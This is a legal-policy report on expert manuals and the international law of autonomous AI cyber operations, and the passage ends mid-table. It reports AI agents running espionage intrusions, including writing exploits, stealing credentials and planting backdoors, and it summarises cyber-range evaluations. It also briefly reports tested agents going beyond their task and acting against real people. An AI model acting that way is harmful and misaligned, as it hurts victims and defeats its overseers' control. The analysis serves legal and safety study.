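# Expert Manuals and the International Law of Autonomous AI Cyber Operations

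## What expert manuals are and what an AI-run cyber operation is

An expert manual is a non-binding text in which invited experts state and explain the rules of existing international law on a subject. Lawyers have written such manuals for war at sea and for air and missile warfare. The standard manuals on operations against computer networks are the Tallinn Manuals of 2013 and 2017, which international groups of experts drafted at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. No government signed the manuals, and courts do not have to follow them. They are influential because states have never concluded a general treaty on what they may do to one another through computers, so government lawyers have few other sources to consult.

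Lawyers are now applying the same method to artificial intelligence. One subject they cover is the AI agent, a program built around a language model that issues commands, reads the results and chooses what to try next. Some agents can break into computer systems with little human direction. How much a manual can do about them depends on its legal status and on how much of an intrusion the agent carries out by itself.

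### Where international law comes from

States make international law, as there is no world parliament to pass it. The usual list of its sources is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states. Under that article, the court applies treaties, custom and general principles of law.

A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law needs no signature. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way and do so in the belief that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A practice that states follow out of convenience or courtesy is not law. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop the law, explains how to tell the two apart in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*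 (2018). This method is hard to apply to cyber operations, because states rarely admit to them and even more rarely explain why they thought them lawful. General principles are ideas, such as good faith, that are found across legal systems. States and scholars disagree about how to identify them, as Weinem notes in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?* (2026).

Article 38 also lists court judgments and the "teachings of the most highly qualified publicists" (scholars of international law), but only as "subsidiary means for the determination of rules of law". A scholar's book can therefore help a judge find a rule but cannot create one. If no treaty, custom or general principle supports a rule stated in a manual, that rule is only a proposal, even if distinguished experts signed the manual.

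The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) states that subsidiary means "are not a source of international law". The draft treats teachings under one heading and the work of expert bodies, whose members serve in their personal capacity, under another. An expert manual could plausibly fall under either. A Council of Europe summary of the drafting lists private expert groups among the bodies whose output the Commission examined.

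More useful for judging manuals are the draft's criteria of weight. They include:

- how representative the experts are;
- how good their reasoning is and how far they agree;
- how states and others have received the work;
- for expert bodies, what method they used and who chose them.

On this account, teachings carry the most weight when they reflect views shared by competent people from different legal systems and regions. A manual can therefore carry great weight or almost none, and its weight can vary from rule to rule. The International Law Commission adopted the draft on first reading in 2026, so governments can still ask for changes.

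### Finding the law and making it

Lawyers distinguish *lex lata*, the law as it is, from *lex ferenda*, the law as someone thinks it should be. Expert manuals are presented as containing only *lex lata*. The UN Charter of 1945, for instance, prohibits the use of force between states and does not mention computers. An expert who concludes that a state uses force when it opens a dam's gates by remote command and drowns the people below is interpreting the Charter, because its words can cover these new facts. But a rule that a human must approve every step an AI agent takes is *lex ferenda*, unless the expert can point to a treaty that contains it or to states that follow it because they think it binds them.

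Many questions lie between these two, such as how much disruption amounts to force when nothing is physically broken. The text gives no figure, and experts who supply one have arguably done more than find the rule. The same worry applies even to judges. In a 2024 debate at the International Law Commission, a speaker pointed to a passage where the Commission's rapporteur had written that a court could "help to shape the contours of a rule". The speaker observed that this seemed to give courts a gap-filling role beyond the auxiliary one that subsidiary means are supposed to have. Private experts have a weaker claim to such a role than a court, because states at least agreed to set up the court.

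Four bodies of law can apply to an AI-run operation. The peacetime rules, chiefly respect for sovereignty and the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, limit what a state may do abroad. The law on resort to force governs when a state may use force, including in self-defence. The law of armed conflict governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, whoever began it. The law of state responsibility determines when conduct counts as a state's own and what that state then owes the victim.

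### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder then gains access, either with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software. Getting in through a flaw requires discovering it and writing an exploit, the input or code that turns the flaw into a way in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills.

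The first machine is rarely the one the intruder wants, so the next stage is movement, in which the intruder collects more passwords, gains higher privileges and works across the network towards the machines that matter. In many company networks the main target is an administrator's account, because whoever holds it controls all the computers in that part of the network. In the last stage, extraction or damage, the intruder copies files out, deletes or encrypts them, or sends commands to machinery that the computers control. Before this last stage, a spy and a saboteur do much the same things, which is difficult for lawyers because so much of the law depends on effects.

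AI agents now do work at all of these stages. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that intruders had misused its Claude model in an espionage campaign. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), the Lieber Institute's account of a workshop on military cyber operations, quotes Anthropic's list of what Claude did: it tested the targets' systems for flaws, wrote its own exploit code, harvested usernames and passwords, created backdoors, and extracted private data, which it sorted by intelligence value. People had chosen the targets. Because the campaign was espionage, it provides no evidence about damage, but an agent that has administrator rights needs only ordinary commands to delete what it finds.

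### Who decides each step

Cyber operations that use AI differ in how much a person decides. In some, the AI only answers questions, such as how a certain flaw works, and an operator types the commands. In others, an AI agent issues commands itself but waits for human approval at set points, such as before it enters a new network or copies data. In a third kind, the agent receives an objective, then chooses and carries out the steps without real-time human approval. The term "AI-enabled cyber operation" covers all three kinds, while "autonomous cyber operation" means only the third.

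Real operations do not always fit neatly into one category. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, put the automated share of the 2025 campaign at 80 to 90 percent, which leaves people with a small part of the work but possibly the most important decisions. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* suggested that AI-powered security work might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people directed and checked the models. That view has quickly become outdated. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published on 1 December, in which agents received an objective "and nothing else" and worked out the rest by their own research.

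Kraprayoon and Ee reserve the name "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that independently run whole campaigns at the level of the best criminal groups and state hackers. Governments have reasons to want such systems. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, which Kraprayoon and Ee quote, the United States promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defending and disrupting networks.

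Even an agent that acts alone normally works towards a goal that a person set, but it may not keep to that goal. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents being tested went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. Lawyers therefore need to ask about more than who chose the goal.

### What AI agents could do by December 2026

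Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months.

The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of model usage into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched. The doubt about discovery matters less to an intruder than it might seem, because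 lists of known flaws are public and many owners are slow to repair them.

A second measure is how long a task an agent can finish unaided, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks of about 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert over eight hours, so it reached the limit of what the test could measure. The tasks are self-contained puzzles, though, and few people have been timed on the long ones.

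Cyber ranges come closer to a real operation. A range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry an attack from one machine to the next. In the same round of testing, a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Both models started with a foothold in the network, which nobody was defending. AISI acknowledged that such results did not show how the models would do against defended systems.

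Later tests removed some of that help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested OpenAI's models against current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63 percent of the time on the easy challenges and 30 percent on the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The consultancy Booz Allen tested the access stage. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos broke into a network from outside without credentials and took it over, while every other model in the test failed.

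The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, followed many of the standard recommendations for defence and did not deliberately leave a way in. The agents started without a password and had to recover the scrambled form of the password belonging to the research division's chief administrator. In practice, the scrambled form is enough to open that division's Windows machines.

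| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

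Some of the reservations Zorz lists are serious. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers they were meant to break into first. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of how well agents move through a network than of how well they break into one, and it provides little evidence of whether they can stay hidden from an alert defender. However, AISI thought larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve the results.

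OpenAI's safeguards were switched off for the test, so a member of the public could not simply repeat it. A state could repeat it with its own models, and others might be able to with a good enough open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed frontier models in hacking by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but it declined to predict whether they would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

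Such an operation costs a few hundred dollars an attempt, which would deter almost no government. The legal difficulty is that much of the law depends on what a state or a commander knew, intended or could have foreseen, while an agent that works for fifteen hours with only an objective to guide it takes steps that no person considered beforehand. This may change little, because a state that launches an agent is responsible for it as for any other instrument, and experts may need only to restate the existing rules carefully. But rules that assume human judgement may also leave gaps that interpretation cannot close, in which case states would have to close them by making new law.

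## How the Tallinn Manuals were written and how to read their rules

The Tallinn Manuals use a method borrowed from earlier manuals on conventional war. A sponsor invites experts, who draft short numbered statements of law, known as black-letter rules, and debate the wording until all of them accept it. A commentary beneath each rule gives their reasons and records their disagreements. Reviewers and, more recently, governments comment on the drafts, but the text appears under the experts' names alone.

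### Manuals for war at sea and in the air

Expert manuals on war go back at least to the Oxford Manual of 1880, but the closest models for Tallinn are more recent. Between 1988 and 1994 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law held a series of round tables in San Remo, Italy, for diplomats, naval experts and lawyers. The institute adopted the resulting San Remo Manual in 1994. It was the first comprehensive text on the law of naval war drafted since 1913, and it covers matters such as blockades, contraband and attacks on merchant ships. The manual allows a warship to attack a neutral merchant ship reasonably believed to be running a blockade, but only if the ship, after a warning, clearly refuses to stop or resists a search.

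Sixteen years later, Israeli forces boarded ships that were trying to break the blockade of Gaza, and the Israeli government cited the San Remo Manual to justify the boarding. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council cited the same manual and found the seizure unlawful. Both argued from the same rules but disagreed about how those rules applied to the blockade.

Harvard University's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research began a similar project on air and missile warfare in 2003, and its manual states the law as of 2009. The drafters had to account for states having joined different treaties. The United States, for instance, never joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, so the commentary points out where US practice is consistent with it. The manual consists of black-letter rules adopted by consensus, each followed by commentary, a format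 the Tallinn Manuals later used. The core group of 24 experts included Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law who later directed both published editions of the Tallinn Manual.

### Drafting the rules

In 2007 a wave of hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia. If the operations amounted to an armed attack, Estonia had a right to defend itself by force and its NATO allies could join in. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) recall in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that "Government legal advisers had no ready answers." In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), the multinational research centre in Tallinn behind the manuals, invited a group of experts to work out answers. NATO accredits the centre but neither funds nor commands it.

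Twenty experts wrote the first manual, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), which has 95 rules. Each expert researched and drafted some of the rules. Teams reworked the drafts and brought them to the whole group, which held eight three-day meetings in Tallinn between 2010 and 2012. An editorial committee then checked the commentary, outside specialists reviewed it, and the experts approved the final text in July 2012.

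Every expert had to agree to a rule before it could go in. The organisers invited observers, including some from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), who joined the discussions and drafting but could not block a rule.

The experts had little direct evidence of what states thought the law required of them in cyberspace. They relied instead on general treaties, the ICRC's study of customary law, the Harvard manual and the military manuals of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the experts had helped write those four military manuals. Schmitt admits in the introduction to the 2013 manual that it would be "an exaggeration" to call every assertion in it an incontrovertible restatement of the law. He adds that the experts ultimately based their conclusions about which rules were customary on their own knowledge and experience. This is a weakness, because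 custom is supposed to come from the practice and beliefs of states. Using one expert manual as evidence for another is also slightly circular.

Where the evidence was thin, the experts wrote the rule broadly. If they agreed that an old principle applied to computers but hesitated to say how far, the rule states only the principle and the commentary records the competing views. A short, general rule can therefore mean that the experts could not agree on anything more specific.

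The first manual covered the use of force and armed conflict, but most hostile cyber operations are less serious than either. In 2013 the CCDCOE started a second project to add peacetime law. The new group was more diverse, with members from Belarus, China, Japan and Thailand, but critics still question who gets to write such texts. This report returns to that objection when it discusses the authors' standing. The subjects ranged from human rights to outer space, so specialists in each field wrote the first drafts. Editors and outside reviewers revised these before the group debated them in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016.

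In *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), Schmitt describes the manual as an "objective restatement of the *lex lata*" as it stood in June 2016. It has 154 rules, and the CCDCOE credits nineteen experts as its authors. The second group of experts wrote the peacetime rules and replaced the first nine rules of the old manual. The remaining old rules moved into the new edition with some changes, which members of the first group approved. According to the introduction, each part represents only the views of the group responsible for it. Schmitt and Pakkam later wrote that the second group had also adopted the first group's rules on force, which would mean that more experts supported those rules than the introduction indicates.

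The 2017 edition also renumbered the earlier rules. Rule 32 concerns attacks on civilians in the 2013 edition but espionage in the 2017 edition, so a reference to a Tallinn rule is of little use unless it includes the edition.

### The consultations with states

Governments had little involvement in the first manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment on the drafts in what became known as the Hague Process. There were three two-day meetings, the first in April 2015, according to the CCDCOE's *Over 50 States Consult Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Members of the expert group briefed the delegations and discussed draft chapters with them, and some governments also sent written comments. More than fifty states took part, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as Jensen (2018), a member of both expert groups, notes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*.

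The Netherlands mainly provided access. A Dutch official told Lawfare for *Tallinn 2.0* that the government had used "its diplomatic channels to send out invitations". The talks were unofficial and confidential, which probably made it easier for government lawyers to speak openly. The experts then decided what to do with the comments. Schmitt writes that many of the written comments led to further refinement of the text. Because the talks were confidential, readers cannot tell which passages changed or which government asked for each change.

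A state did not endorse anything by attending the consultations. When the manual came out, Defense Daily reported the Dutch foreign minister as saying that only states could give "formal and binding guidance" on how international law applies to cyber events. The consultations do give the manual some weight under the International Law Commission's draft criteria, because they make it less likely that the experts overlooked a serious objection. But one of those criteria is how states received the finished work, which comments on a draft cannot show.

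### The third edition

Tallinn Manual 3.0 had not been published by December 2026, so the 2017 edition is still current. The CCDCOE launched the project in 2021 and expected it to take five years. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) recorded a later timetable in a set of workshop reports, with talks with states in 2024 and 2025, a finished manuscript in 2026 and publication in 2027. In mid-November 2026, the CCDCOE's home page listed no third edition among its news and recent publications.

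Schmitt is again the director, and he and Marko Milanovic, a professor at the University of Reading, are the general editors. Milanovic's Just Security biography, *Marko Milanovic*, calls the project "ongoing". The centre has asked for help more widely than before, setting up an online tool through which experts anywhere could suggest changes to the rules and commentary. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced, in *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, that two of its lawyers had contributed on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The announcement did not name the edition, but it was presumably the third.

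The main reason for a revision is that states have begun to say what they think the law is. In 2016 the experts could find few public government statements on how the law applied to cyber operations. By October 2026, 37 states had published positions, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In the University of Reading's announcement of the project, Schmitt argued that the manual had to take account of such statements to remain "an accurate reflection of the current state of the law".

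Schmitt and Pakkam treat these published national positions as *opinio juris*, which counts towards customary law, and hold that only states can interpret international law authoritatively. If enough states reject a Tallinn rule, the new group of experts can therefore hardly keep it as a statement of existing law. But the 37 states with published positions are fewer than a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and the silence of the others does not show that they agree. The Estonian ministry's record also distinguishes an interpretation of the law from actual customary law. A later section examines how far governments have followed the existing rules.

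The same record lists sovereignty, intervention, due diligence (a state's disputed duty to prevent harm from its territory) and collective countermeasures (help from other states in answering a breach) among the subjects that were discussed significantly. Its examples of areas the new manual might add are investment, trade and environmental law. AI is not among these examples, but the general rules on espionage or the use of force would still apply to a state's AI agents.

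### Reading a rule and its commentary

A black-letter rule shows what every member of the group could accept, which may be less than most of them believed. If the rule correctly states customary law, it binds every state, except possibly those that persistently objected to it. A lawyer who relies on a rule therefore has to check the treaties and state practice cited for it.

Experts can also agree unanimously on a rule but disagree about what its words mean. All the experts behind the first manual agreed that a cyber attack on civilians was unlawful, but they disagreed about which operations counted as attacks. This matters because many of the restrictions on targeting do not apply to operations that are not attacks. The question was still unsettled when it came up at the CCDCOE's 2026 conference, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*.

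Such disagreements appear in the commentary, and its wording roughly indicates how many experts held each view. Jensen explains the main expressions, and the table adds his examples.

| Wording in the commentary | What it usually means | Example from Tallinn 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "The majority" | The group split into a majority and a minority | A state violates sovereignty if its agent spies by computer while physically in the target state |
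| "Some of the Experts" | Several experts, or a small minority | A victim state must first try lawful forms of pressure that are likely to work |
| "A few of the Experts" | One or two experts | A state has enough control over a person, for a given human right, if it controls that person's exercise of the right |
| "The Experts acknowledged a view" | None of the experts held it | A diplomatic mission's premises are inviolable without exception |

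These expressions are still imprecise. A majority of nineteen experts could be ten people or seventeen, and Schmitt warns readers of the first manual not to attribute any view in the commentary to a particular member. A view that only one or two experts held is not necessarily wrong, because states make the law and are free to adopt that view.

### Rule 32 and an AI agent that only copies files

Espionage is a good test of this way of reading because AI agents have already taken part in it and the experts agreed on so little. The first manual left out most of the subject, since copying files seldom relates to the use of force. For the second, the CCDCOE and Syracuse University held a workshop on cyber espionage in 2015, and the experts eventually settled on a single sentence, which states that "peacetime cyber espionage by States does not per se violate international law" but that "the method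 by which it is carried out might do so". Jensen finds the tone "almost apologetic", because the experts avoided saying that espionage was permitted.

The commentary defines cyber espionage as any act that uses cyber capabilities secretly or under false pretences to gather, or try to gather, information. The rule applies only to states and does not affect national law. Many states make it a crime to spy on them, and some of them legally authorise their own services to spy on others.

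The experts agreed that an unlawful method can make an act of espionage unlawful, but they could not agree on which methods are unlawful. They disagreed even about simple cases:

- When a state copies data from abroad, the majority thought that it broke no rule of international law. A few experts believed that the copying could at some point become so severe that it was unlawful.
- When a state's agent enters the target country and plugs a USB drive into a government computer, the majority thought that the state violated the target's sovereignty. The other experts treated espionage as an exception to sovereignty. None of them thought that the copying itself was the breach.
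- A defender may set out false but tempting data, called a honeypot, to attract intruders and study them. All the experts accepted this. They divided over booby-trapped files that release malicious software on the intruder's own system, which the majority considered completely permissible.

Much of this depends on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. Tallinn 2.0 treats it as a rule, but Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, objected soon after the manual was published. More evidence will be available for the next edition. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, reports that most NATO allies with published positions treat sovereignty as a rule but would not find a breach if the effects were negligible. The United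 Kingdom, with some support from the United States, treats it as a principle.

Suppose a state's intelligence service runs an AI agent from its own territory and tells it to copy research files from a foreign company. The agent breaks in and sends the files back without damaging anything. A legal adviser who had only Tallinn 2.0 could conclude that this was cyber espionage, since its definition covers "any act" and does not require a person to carry out each step. All the experts agreed that espionage is not unlawful in itself, and most thought that remote copying broke no rule. The adviser could therefore say that the operation was probably lawful under international law, but warn that the people who launched it might have committed a crime under the target state's law.

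The adviser could not say that remote copying is always lawful. The few experts who disagreed thought that severity mattered, but Jensen's account gives no threshold for the number of files, their importance or the harm to the victim. When people did the work, the cost of each intrusion somewhat limited how much a state could steal. An AI agent's attempt now costs only a few hundred dollars, so a state could send agents against hundreds of companies at once. Under the minority view, the case against a campaign on that scale would be stronger than the case against a single theft, while the majority view offers no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

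It also matters how the agent got in. If an officer carried it into the country on a USB drive, most of the experts would find a violation of sovereignty, even if the agent then copied the same files. The case is harder if an officer launches the agent from home, but it installs itself on a machine in the target country and makes its decisions there. The majority's reasoning depended on the physical presence of someone acting for the state, so the adviser would probably treat this as a remote operation. But the experts had no reason in 2016 to consider software that decides for itself what to do after it arrives, so it would be hard to claim that they settled the point.

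The biggest difficulty is that "only copies files" describes the operation's result, whereas Rule 32 makes the method decisive. To reach the files, the agent might have turned off security software, changed passwords or crashed a server, and the adviser would have to assess each of these acts under the other peacetime rules. A human hacker can tell the adviser beforehand which techniques the operation will use, but an agent given only an objective chooses them along the way. The adviser can therefore clear such an operation in advance only by limiting what the agent may do, for example by forbidding it to change or delete anything on the target's machines beyond what entry requires, and then checking its logs. Rule 32 does not require these precautions.

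## The Lieber Manual and the claim that AI changes only the scale of the problem

Work on the Tallinn Manuals ended in 2016, before AI agents could break into networks by themselves. Michael Schmitt, who directed both editions, is now preparing the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* with Professor Sean Watts. The institute is a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, and the project was earlier known as the West Point Manual.

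Participants at two meetings connected with the project concluded that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, so existing law is enough. If they are right, an expert manual suits AI-run operations well, because it need only restate rules that already bind states. If they are wrong, the law has gaps, some of which only states can close.

### The project at West Point

Drafting began on 15 January 2025 with a meeting of the directors and drafters. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, manages the project. The partners include the US Naval War College, the Army Cyber Institute, the Netherlands Defence Academy, and the universities of Oxford, Reading and Singapore. Much of the work takes place at workshops, each on a single subject. The Naval War College has covered the law of the sea and chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and Brigham Young University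 has covered military operations that are not attacks. The Strauss Center at the University of Texas held a session with AI companies.

Watts told a workshop in Singapore in April 2026 that the manual project had at first concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *AI Manual Workshop*, a report by the event's host, the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law (NUS CIL), describes his talk. A manual limited to those weapons would hardly have covered an agent that steals files or shuts down a server. The directors later widened the project to other military uses of AI, such as software that advises commanders. According to NUS CIL's *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law*, it now also covers AI-enabled cyber capabilities and draws on human rights law and the law of state responsibility.

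According to Watts, specialists contribute to the text, editors review it, and a "red team" looks for weaknesses in it. As of April 2026, consultations with states and outside experts were still to come. Like their predecessors at Tallinn, the drafters rely on the sources listed in Article 38 and say that they are not creating law. Watts added that they wanted to record a broad range of reasonable legal views rather than promote one position. This approach suits a subject on which lawyers disagree, but it could also make some rules short and general, as happened at Tallinn.

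The institute expects the project to run into 2027, and NUS CIL gives 2028 as the year of publication. The institute has so far posted no draft rules or commentary on its project page. Outsiders can read only reports of some of the meetings and a special issue of the *Asia-Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law* from the Singapore workshop. The claim about degree and kind therefore comes from people helping to shape the manual. It is not yet one of the manual's rules, and the drafters could still abandon it.

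### Two meetings that reached the same conclusion

The first meeting was a panel that the Lieber Institute led in September 2025, at a symposium on cyber operations and international law at American University in Washington. Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, reports the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The panel thought that AI might not change how the law of armed conflict applied to cyber operations, but made states' existing duties more complex. Bobenrieth notes that when cyber operations were new, scholars and states had found that they differed in kind from older forms of warfare. With AI, the panel saw mainly "a difference in degree". It acknowledged that substantive legal problems might become more apparent over time.

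The second meeting was an online workshop to support the manual's section on cyber operations. The project page lists the dates as 12 and 13 October 2025, but Klonowska's report for the Lieber Institute lists them as 12 and 13 November. November is almost certainly right, because 12 October was a Sunday and 13 October was a public holiday in the United States.

Participants in the workshop agreed that AI changes three things. Victims find it harder to detect an operation, because the malicious software can rewrite its own code to get past known defences. Operations may also succeed more often and on a larger scale. Finally, AI is easier to adopt in cyber operations than in physical weapons, because it doesn't require robots that work in physical conditions such as mud or rain.

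They disagreed about what followed. Some pointed out that the possible effects of a cyber operation stayed the same, and concluded that AI introduced "a different degree, but not a different kind" of operation. Others replied that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to predict its implications, and that the number of operations might soon exceed states' capacity to fix their weaknesses. They wanted scholars to revisit legal conclusions as capabilities grew. Klonowska's own conclusion, which is firmer than the discussion she records, is that AI makes no qualitative difference that would call the existing law into question.

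The two meetings also provide less evidence than two independent studies would. Members of the drafting team took part in the September symposium, and one of the drafters, Scott Sullivan of the Army Cyber Institute, helped to organise the workshop. Their agreement shows what people close to the manual thought in late 2025, so the argument has to stand on its merits. It has three steps:

1. Lawyers judge a cyber operation by its effects, whatever tool produced them.
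2. AI does not add new kinds of effect to those that cyber operations already have.
3. The existing rules are therefore sufficient for cyber operations that use AI.

### Effects that nobody intended

Most states accept the general idea behind the premise about effects. Antonio Coco, a lawyer at the University of Essex, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that they regard international law as "technologically neutral", meaning that it applies whatever technology a state uses. The September panel reasoned similarly that because an operation's consequences make it an attack, the use of AI "may ultimately be irrelevant". Coco adds that neutrality does not by itself solve the problems that autonomous machines cause.

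*Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan 2026) examines whether a state breaks the UN Charter's ban on force when its AI agent does damage that nobody intended. Buchan concludes that states have rejected both intention and negligence as elements of the ban, and that a breach depends on whether the state caused the damage. It is easy to show that the damage would not have happened if the state had not launched the system, but harder to decide how remote a consequence the state must answer for. Some courts require a direct effect. The United States speaks of effects that an operation "proximately" causes, while Australia, New Zealand and the African Union ask whether the effect was reasonably foreseeable.

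Buchan prefers foreseeability, and he applies it strictly. If a state deploys a system without enough training and testing to predict its behaviour, almost anything the system does counts as foreseeable. In his most difficult case, a state programs software to copy data from a foreign network, but the software deletes the data or shuts the network down on its own. He thinks a state that launches such software without reasonable confidence in its behaviour should be responsible for any force that results. He believed the technology was not yet that advanced. But after the incident in which agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute acted against real people, a state would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such behaviour.

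On this reading, a state can break the ban on force even though no person meant to do harm, which supports the premise. But foreseeability also limits the premise, because it still matters what a state knew or should have known. Suppose two states each send an agent to copy files, and each agent instead wrecks a power station. One state barely tested its agent, while the other tested thoroughly and had good reason to trust the results. On Buchan's test, the careless state has used force and the careful one may not have, although the damage is the same.

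### Rules that assume a person is deciding

Other rules depend more directly on people. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan and decide on an attack must take precautions. Even in peacetime, the effects-based premise has exceptions. Rule 32 of Tallinn 2.0 makes the legality of espionage depend on the method used. Jonathan Kwik, one of the new manual's drafters, told the Singapore workshop that modern legal systems assume human intention, control and accountability, and that AI systems do not fit these assumptions neatly.

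Some critics think this calls for new law. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes about drones that reportedly chose and killed soldiers in Ukraine without human intervention. He argues that international law governs human decisions, and that states need rules that reach beyond individual human intent. His examples are physical weapons, but a cyber agent that picks its own targets raises the same difficulty.

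The usual reply is that people still make decisions, only earlier. Drexx Laggui, another speaker in Singapore, described a fictional case in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake within milliseconds. Nobody could have reviewed that choice in time, but investigators could examine the training data, the tests, the logs and the order to deploy the weapon. This is a good answer to who is responsible afterwards, but a weaker one where the law expects someone to exercise judgement during the operation, for example by calling off an attack when circumstances change.

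The difficulty is clear in a rule discussed at the November workshop, under which civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Most participants thought that a civilian who no longer controlled or oversaw an AI cyber tool was no longer taking part, even if that person had built it. They compared this with someone who plants a roadside bomb and leaves, and made an exception for people likely to do the same thing again. A civilian could therefore launch an agent, walk away and regain protection while the agent kept working inside the enemy's network for another fifteen hours.

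The existing rule answers this case, so there is strictly no gap. But it links the loss of protection to what a person is doing, and the hostile activity now continues without the person. A bomb waiting beside a road is an imperfect comparison for an agent searching for its next target. The participants also could not agree about engineers who maintain military AI. Some thought engineers lost protection only while changing the system. Others thought they lost it for as long as they were available to change it, which could mean the whole length of a contract.

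### Whether AI adds new kinds of effect

The premise about kinds of effect is easier to defend. In the tests and the espionage campaign described earlier, agents stole passwords, moved through networks and copied files, as human intruders have done for decades.

A possible exception is damage to AI systems themselves. Workshop participants discussed data poisoning, in which an intruder adds malicious material to the data from which a model learns. If the poisoned model then writes code for other systems, the fault spreads, and its source becomes harder to find at each step. Samuel White of NUS CIL argued in Singapore that the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force gave only partial guidance on data poisoning in peacetime. But a person can poison data without AI, and the eventual results, such as a malfunctioning machine or a wrong decision, are familiar, so AI mostly adds a new kind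 of target.

The recent history of cyber law still gives a reason for caution, which Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, discusses in his Lieber Institute piece on the 2026 Tallinn conference. The states that drafted Additional Protocol I in 1977 could hardly have predicted how valuable digital data would become, and lawyers still dispute whether data is an "object" that the treaty protects. Liivoja concludes that technology-neutral wording does not always prevent uncertainty when technology changes. The law became uncertain in that case because something new had become worth attacking, and the same could happen again as governments and companies come to rely on AI models.

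### What is left after three layers

Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two Dutch officers and academics who helped organise the November workshop, ask how much of the legal difficulty comes from using AI in cyber operations. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), they separate out three layers of older problems and look at what remains.

| Layer | Example of the difficulty | Where else it arises |
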